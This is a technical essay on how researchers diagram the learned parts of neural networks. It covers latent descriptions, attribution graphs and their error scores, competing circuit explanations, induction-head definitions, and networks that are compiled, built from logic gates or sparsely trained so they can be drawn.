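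Prose descriptions sometimes misled people by including too much. One latent responded to "expected to", and its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A reader therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the latent strongly. The pattern, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, doesn't mention anticipation. Everyone who saw the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the prose description left it out.

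The prose descriptions worked much better than the formal patterns in two cases. In one, the latent responded to days of the week, but more strongly when they appeared in full sentences. Many people who saw the pattern `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The prose description mentioned "specific events", so people who read it wrote longer phrases.

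The study is encouraging but small. On average, six people read each description, and 12 tosses of a fair coin would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time. Boggust and colleagues chose latents for which both descriptions were accurate, so the experiment tested how well people read accurate descriptions. Short prose might have done as well as the patterns, but the readers saw only long prose.

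Huang and colleagues had expected a formal language to require special training, but these readers managed with a short explanation and one example. The study measured whether readers could predict the latent's behaviour, which is close to, but not the same as, measuring whether they agreed with one another.

### What the patterns leave out

A latent can have several correct patterns. For instance, `[:symbol German:]` and `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` would match mostly the same text. Boggust and colleagues compare this to programming, where there are many ways to write the same function and style guides recommend the most readable. The language also doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes the capitalized "Fruit", and the explainer sometimes lists both spellings and sometimes only one. An application note like IEC's could set a rule for capitalization.

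Some patterns are too terse. The explainer wrote `[:field musician:]` for a latent that responds to the names of famous musicians, and a reader would wrongly expect the latent to respond strongly to "guitarist". The language also doesn't solve the problem of polysemantic latents. It can join two unrelated meanings with a vertical bar, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but a latent with many meanings gets a long list that is hard to interpret.

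A semantic regex describes what activates a latent but not what the latent does next, which is the most serious gap for a circuit diagram. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` doesn't show whether the latent makes the model more likely to write a time zone, a place or a full stop. The description of neuron 2760 that left out "John" had the same gap. Boggust and colleagues note that researchers who trace circuits have still needed skilled people to relabel latents by role.

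Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could distinguish input features from output features. Researchers can already write labels from a component's effects. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes giving a model an empty image, turning up one latent and asking the model what it sees. Combining this answer with the images that most activate the latent improved the labels. A notation could likewise give each component two patterns, one for its inputs and one for its effects.

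### New words for machine concepts

Prose labels and semantic regexes both use existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this can hide differences between human and machine concepts. They discuss OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", whose activation roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. They would call its concept `sentiment_M`, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. Like G1073, the name discourages readers from assuming too much, but it still hints at where to start.

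One objection to coining new words is that people could use longer descriptions instead. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to describe one each time, and that a short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". Another objection is that machine concepts will become more like human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the two to differ more as machines surpass people, and they point out that four leading chess grandmasters have learned concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program. They assume that machine and human concepts differ, so the case for new words is strongest where experiments have found a difference.

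One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Training changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses that word. In one test, the model had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by repeated guessing. The original model nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of success after 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. A new word for "diverse" made the guesses much more varied and the model much more likely to find the number.

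In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. On average, a new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked the model to explain each word in English, and replaced the word in the request with its explanation. The explanations moved the model 83% of the way, while the best single-word synonyms averaged 39%.

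Each new word refers to something definite, because it has its own list of numbers in the model. But the word is an input to the network, so it can't label a neuron or latent on a diagram unless somebody finds the component that responds to it.

One very odd synonym was "lack", which the model produced for a new word meaning "answer in a single sentence". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the model's average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never been given the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

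The two models apparently both gave "lack" a meaning that English speakers don't. This could be a problem for automatic labelling, in which one model writes a label and another scores it. If both interpret a word in the same unusual way, the label could score well and still mislead people. Boggust and colleagues' experiment could catch such a label, because people had to use the descriptions to make predictions.

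## What the lines between components mean

A line in a circuit diagram always means that current can pass freely between the points it joins. In the 1970s, AI researchers found that it is harder to give a fixed meaning to lines between boxes with English labels.

Many of them stored facts in semantic networks, diagrams in which named links join nodes that stand for things or ideas. William Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, pointed out that nobody had a theory of what the links meant. One of his examples describes a man called John:

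```
JOHN
  HEIGHT   6 FEET
  HIT      MARY
```

The first link gives the value of one of John's attributes, while the second records that John did something to Mary. If the second link worked like the first, Mary would be the value of John's "hit". People switch between the two meanings without noticing because they know the words, but somebody has to specify each link's type for a program that draws conclusions from the network.

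A single link could change its meaning too. To record that John is over 6 feet tall, most people would put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the HEIGHT link, so the link would lead to a condition instead of a value. A node with links to TELEPHONE and BLACK could represent the idea of a black telephone or the claim that telephones are black. Woods concluded that anyone who presents such a notation has to state what its links mean. HEIGHT could become "has a height equal to", and then both of John's links would be relations between two nodes.

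### How to build an attribution graph

Researchers who draw the insides of language models have been more careful about their lines. Every line in an attribution graph has a formula. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described how they build these graphs at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

1. They replace the MLP layers, whose nonlinear functions make it hard to work out how much one component contributes to another. The replacement is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
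2. They run the original model on one prompt and record how strongly each attention head connects each pair of tokens. They then treat those strengths as constants, along with the numbers that normalisation divides by.
3. They add an error node at each layer and token for the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these corrections, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
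4. They calculate the lines between the active latents, the tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs.
5. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines.
6. They group similar latents into larger boxes by hand.

The value of a line from a source latent s to a target latent t is

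A = a × w

where a is the source's activation and w is an effective weight. To get w, they add up all the routes from the direction that s writes to the direction that t reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The lines into a latent add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active.

In one example, a small 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues put all three in one box. The diagram has lines from "Digital" and "Analytics" to a box for "say DA_", and suppressing either word's latents weakened the activity of the latents in that box, as expected from the diagram.

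They tried several automatic ways of grouping latents, but none produced all the groups they needed. They also didn't measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge.

### One line with two values

Suppose that a source latent on an earlier token has an activation of 2, and a single attention head carries its contribution to the current token. After the head's weights have transformed the source's direction, its dot product with the target's direction is 0.5. If the head's attention to the earlier token is 0.9, the line's value is

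2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9

On another prompt, the source's activation is again 2, but the head's attention to that token is only 0.1:

2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1

The latents, the model's weights and the formula for the line are the same for both prompts, but the line is nine times as strong on the first. Pruning might remove it on the second.

In a transistor, too, the connection between two terminals depends on the signal at a third, and the transistor's symbol shows all three. Engineers also freeze transistors, much as Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention. In small-signal analysis, engineers replace a transistor with simple parts whose values are accurate only near one operating point. But they have equations for the new values when the operating point changes, whereas an attribution graph has no line showing what set the attention to 0.9.

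Sometimes the graph leaves out the connection that would explain the model's prediction. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that an induction head attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods explained this case better. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, their graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but not to anything that explained how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

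A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs, which is roughly like drawing the transistor's third terminal. This makes the graphs more complicated, because attention depends on pairs of latents, one on each token. If each token has about a hundred active latents, there are about 10,000 possible pairs for a single head connecting two tokens.

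### Looking for weights that stay the same

Some routes don't involve attention. A source latent can reach a target latent on the same token directly through the residual stream, and this route has the same weight on every prompt. In principle, a general diagram of the network could show these fixed weights.

In practice, millions of latents share the stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent for naming a game, many had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by adjusting each fixed weight, V, for how strongly the two latents are active together in real text:

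V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target. The result describes the chosen text as well as the network, so another collection of text would give different values.

The adjustment also hides some important connections. If one latent always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" latents. Attribution graphs normally show only active latents, but a diagram may need to include an inactive one to explain why the model answered a question.

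Fixed weights were much more useful in arithmetic. Most connections made sense among latents active on sums of two numbers below 100. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed into latents for outputting a number that ends in 5. A general diagram may therefore be realistic for a narrow subject in which people can check every input.

### How much of the model a graph explains

Error nodes mark the parts of a computation that a graph doesn't explain. Suppose a latent's total input is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from one latent, 0.4 from others and 0.2 from an error node. About 13% of the input is then unexplained, and it can't be traced further back because error nodes have no lines into them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led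 the model to refuse.

Researchers use two scores to measure how much error nodes contribute. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step of a three-step chain, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

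One graph that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025 had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four transcoder designs averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts, so about 38% of the influence on the output still started at error nodes. Because the 2025 figures are for a single graph, comparing them with the 2026 averages doesn't show how much transcoders have improved.

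Pruning reduces completeness further. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to four sizes:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams that readers see contain even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem".

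A graph with no error nodes could also be wrong, because a transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output by a different method from the model's. One check is to replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, without error corrections, and measure how often the next token stays the same. For the 18-layer model, it stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small.

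Another check is to change a latent in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted and measured effects of one latent on another had a correlation of 0.72. One layer later, changes in the rebuilt and original models pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8). The differences grew over later layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

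Individual tests can be both impressive and puzzling. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the output changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the output was 91.

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a later year. An earlier study by other researchers explained this behaviour with neurons that favour years after whichever starting year the prompt gives. Goodfire studied the same behaviour and found latents that seemed relevant, but the most influential one favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire suggests that this mismatch may have come from looking at one latent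 in isolation.

The type of transcoder also affects what a line means. On a puzzle about capital cities, a graph from single-layer transcoders had a path through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders merged them into latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but a single line may stand for a series of steps in the model.

A graph can also go out of date when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights and kept using the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Scores on prompts about related facts hardly changed. The replacement score is therefore the better check when reusing a diagram after an update, because much of the damage can fail to show up in completeness.

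### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Full coverage still wouldn't settle which lines to draw, because several circuits can produce the same behaviour. A simple example is XOR, a logic function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

```
(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)
```

Different arrangements of logic gates can compute XOR correctly for all four possible inputs, even though their intermediate steps differ. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit inside it, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's activations fitted 535.8 different logic-gate interpretations.

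They also started from two candidate methods and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the methods' intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Such experiments are supposed to identify the mechanism a network uses, but these supported both methods.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but it levelled off after four functions. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative interpretations than these toy networks do.

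In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences about John and Mary. They looked for a small set of connections that could choose the right name with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but had only 96 connections in common.

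Chen and colleagues argue that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. That is less certain, because their tests set over 96% of GPT-2's connections to zero, which never happens in normal use. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The remaining network still had 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections, missing only the 96 that the two sets share. Either those 96 are crucial, or the second set works only when most of the network is off.

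Another of their experiments shows how much one line's importance can depend on the others. Three connections on their own chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two made it choose the wrong name more than two-thirds of the time. Testing the lines one at a time would therefore make all three seem unimportant.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but they mostly worked on one another's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most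 runs.

They also found that most circuit studies don't really test the lines, because researchers usually keep all of every component's outgoing connections, including those not in the diagram. This raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections drawn. The evidence in such studies supports the choice of components more than the lines between them.

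The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits found by two automatic methods, scoring overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. With that method, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more between examples.

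Some of the variation may be real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another, which suggests that the model handles the variants differently. A single circuit drawn for the whole task could therefore merge several mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. People who only want to predict or control a model might be happy with any circuit that works. Having several explanations is more of a problem for a shared notation, because two careful researchers could publish diagrams with almost no lines in common, and readers wouldn't know whether the researchers disagreed. At a minimum, each diagram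 should come with the search method, the inputs, the cutoff and the share of repeated runs in which each line appeared.

### Induction heads and other named mechanisms

Researchers share a small vocabulary of named mechanisms. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) lists induction heads, previous-token heads (which attend to the token just before the current one), and duplicate-token heads (which attend to earlier copies of the current token). It also proposes a new type, the Bloom filter head, which checks whether a token has appeared before. No committee approves new names, so they spread if other researchers find them useful.

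The best known is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase by finding what came next last time and copying it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by the researchers who popularised the name, says their earlier definition was vague. They had used the name for heads that combined several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. The paper instead defines induction heads by their copying behaviour, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models.

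The usual test repeats a random sequence of tokens, so that knowledge of ordinary language can't help. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the formula for a head's prefix-matching score:

score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1)

where n is the length of the sequence, often 50, and α(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. The sum runs over the second copy of the sequence. For "cup rain six cup rain six", n is 3, and at the second "cup" the head should attend to the first "rain". If the attention to the correct token is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the three positions, the score is 0.8.

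This score measures only where the head attends, not whether it copies what it finds there. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the attention score is enough, because the ability to copy is spread over nearly all heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) disagrees, because a measure of attention alone was worse at finding training examples that promote induction than one that included what the head writes.

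Researchers also use different cutoffs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with a score above 0.3 as an induction head, which gives 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to be in the top 5% for both attention and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct qualified. A percentage cutoff depends on the other heads in the model, so a head with the same scores could qualify in one model but not in another.

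Even in GPT-2 small, the labels aren't settled. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues labelled four of its heads as induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads and included only two of those four in its list of induction heads.

The name "induction head" describes what a head does when a phrase repeats, but very little of what it does the rest of the time. Some heads fit the definition very well, and the best one in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.94, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). On ordinary text, though, this head is mostly inactive, and it ranked 203rd of 208 heads on a measure of context-dependent activity. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) similarly found that classic induction accounts for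 under 2% of attention on prose.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also extends the name to heads that copy whole concepts, which it distinguishes from heads that copy single tokens, and finds that a few heads do both. Researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The 2022 paper gave them a major role, but later researchers found that other heads handle some kinds of in-context learning.

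Even so, the induction head is probably the closest thing the field has to a standard symbol for a learned component. Its definition doesn't mention any particular model, and anyone can test for it in a new one. To standardize the symbol, researchers would mainly need to agree on the test and the cutoff, and write each head's score beside the symbol as engineers write a resistor's value.

### What the shared tools standardise

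Attribution graphs are easier to share now that several organisations use the same software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed *circuit-tracer*, an open library that Anthropic released. It calculates the graph for a prompt, displays it in a browser and lets users change latents to test the result. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

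Neuronpedia hosts graphs that people can explore without running the software. It also published joint work in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the method.

The tools have made the data and the display fairly standard. A graph has a few types of node, joined by lines with numerical values. In the version Goodfire used, circles are latents, diamonds are error nodes, and squares are input tokens and possible outputs. Someone who has learned to read one graph can follow another and easily see where the explanation is incomplete.

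But a circle means only that a latent was active. An electrical schematic drawn this way would use identical circles for resistors, capacitors and transistors, and identify each with a serial number and a handwritten note. A latent's number refers to one transcoder's dictionary, so it doesn't carry over to another. Its note is a label, which can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, at first thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

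People also still choose which circles to group together. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), software produces the graph, but human experts derive the final circuit from it. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether one latent could represent a common action by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, so two graphs could both have a box labelled "say 'during'" without sharing any latents.

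## Networks built or trained so that they can be drawn

The notations for learned parts described so far are meant for networks that were not trained to be drawn as diagrams. Some researchers instead make networks that are easier to draw. They can write a program and turn it into weights, build the network from logic gates, remove most of the connections, or name some of the parts before training. Each method has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or a need for more computing power or human effort.

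### Programs compiled into weights

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. `select` corresponds to an attention pattern, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected tokens. This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
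fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text "x a x b", it gives 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", one component writes the variable `is_x` into the residual stream as 1 at every "x" and 0 at every other token. An attention head then attends equally to all the tokens so far and writes the average to a different part of the stream. Each variable has its own place, so a reader can look up which numbers represent `is_x`. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), the weights are readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the model learned.

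A diagram of a compiled network can pass all three tests, but somebody has to write the program first. People can do this for tasks like counting or sorting tokens, but nobody knows how to write a program by hand that does what a large language model does. Compiled networks are most useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers already know which program each network implements.

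A newer method learns the program from data before compiling it. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes training that produces a logic circuit in stages, each of which flips the previous answer on some inputs. A compiler then replaces every gate with a small group of ReLU neurons. XOR, for example, can become

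a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 if only one of them is.

The compiled network matches the circuit exactly when its inputs are all zeros and ones. If both inputs are 0.5, the formula gives 1, a result with no logical meaning here. The match also doesn't show that the learned rule is right for inputs missing from the training data. Further training can break the match.

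### Choosing a logic gate by training

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues replaced neurons with logic gates. Each gate has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, which makes four combinations and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, including AND, OR and XOR. The connections between gates are random and never change, so training only chooses each gate's function.

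Ordinary training works by small adjustments, and a gate can't be slightly more like AND. During training, each gate therefore calculates all 16 functions and outputs a weighted average of the results. The functions take a form that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1:

AND = ab  
OR = a + b − ab  
XOR = a + b − 2ab

Each gate has 16 learned scores, which softmax turns into proportions. Suppose the task needs an AND gate and only three functions have noticeable weight:

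| Inputs | Early: 40% AND, 35% OR, 25% XOR | Late: 90% AND, 6% OR, 4% XOR | Final: AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When training ends, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted function. IEC's rectangle with an "&" then describes this gate exactly.

This last step usually has little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. But Gerlach (2026) showed in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that choosing the most likely function for each gate separately can be wrong for the task as a whole, even when one function is much more likely than the others at each gate.

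Logic gate networks do well on easy images but less well on harder ones. Petersen and colleagues' network of 384,000 gates correctly classified 98.47% of MNIST digits, compared with 98.40% for an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos of ten kinds of object, their largest network had 5.12 million gates and reached 62%. The best ordinary fully connected network they listed reached 74%.

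Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues raised this to 86.29% in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), using 61 million gates and a layout borrowed from image models. The best ordinary models get more than 99%. Logic gate networks have been attractive mainly for their speed, since a single processor core can use one to classify over a million MNIST images per second.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they widened a network, because many of its small trees of gates were nearly the same. To measure the difference between two trees, they compared gates in matching positions and counted the input combinations that gave different outputs. The average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86 as the first layer grew from 128 trees to 512.

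A router, also made of gates, improved accuracy by selecting a different group of trees for each input, but it makes the diagram harder to read because the reader has to work out which trees are in use.

### Exact gates with an unclear purpose

A small logic gate network can be readable. Petersen and colleagues used 72 or 144 gates for the MONK's problems, three classic tests in which a program learns a rule about objects with six attributes. Their networks scored between 91% and 100%, and a diagram of 72 gates would fit on a page. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) describes a multiplier learned by a different kind of logic network. It has nine nodes, one more than the minimum for comparable gates. A reader who can multiply binary numbers can check what such a circuit does.

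Petersen and colleagues also counted the gates in a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 gates each. The first layer had many AND, NAND, OR and NOR gates, and the last had mostly XOR and its opposite, XNOR. The count is exact, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a cat. A network like this might have 1,000 outputs in ten groups of 100, one group for each kind of object, and its answer is the group with the most 1s. Each output adds a little evidence for one kind of object, but nobody has named what that evidence is.

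A designer had put an adder in the earlier diagram of 160 gates, though a reader could miss it. A learned network might not contain any familiar module. Its connections don't help the reader much either, because a program chose them at random before training. Each symbol would pass all three tests, but the reader still might not know what any large part of the circuit was for.

Researchers have also tried converting an ordinary network into logic after training. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) reports the first conversion of every block of a pretrained attention network, including the attention, into a logic circuit that runs in its place. The circuit covers only what one task needs. It imitates the original network only where the original is right. Where the original is wrong, the circuit answers from what it learned elsewhere.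 This may make the circuit more accurate, but an inspector could not use it to find out why the original made mistakes.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while removing most of their connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

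They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they fixed every other node at its average activation. A node here is a small unit, such as one neuron or one entry that a layer reads from the stream. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

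The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines which mark the model writes. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Only some nodes keep the same meaning across general Python code.

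Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, much like the RASP program with "[" in place of "x". A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The diagram suggests a way to fool the model. If the threshold is 0.1 and a nested list has two open brackets, the average after 10 tokens is 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so we would expect the model to mistakenly close just one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the full model close a flat list twice by putting extra open brackets in a comment before the list.

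This is unusually good evidence for a diagram of learned parts, because the diagram predicted errors on inputs not used to draw it. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task.

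The biggest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying whole blocks of numbers but can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still said it was difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

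Sparse models might also help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They call these results preliminary.

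### Limiting the active neurons instead

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may take less compute. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to judge which passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% expected from guessing.

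The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons. An ordinary model with the extra neurons scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from limiting activity.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat". Eleven neurons on their own gave this word 95% of its usual probability. Removing those eleven from the full model still left the word with 20% of its usual probability, so other neurons contributed too. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the team found similarly accurate circuits with at most 50 neurons.

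They also used the model to check two common interpretability tools, because they knew which directions its neurons wrote. The closest directions in a transcoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Both tools had the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time, numbers that researchers don't know for ordinary models.

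### When a sparse circuit is misleading

A small, readable circuit can still give the wrong explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated OpenAI's main experiment on a model trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. A sensible version, with "he" and "she" instead, needed about 10 nodes.

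In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In all the examples used for the search, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model can't have relied on choosing the opposite, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. But many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on those sentences.

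Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit. Drori attributes this to the search method rather than to sparse training. Drori's version set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less accurate.

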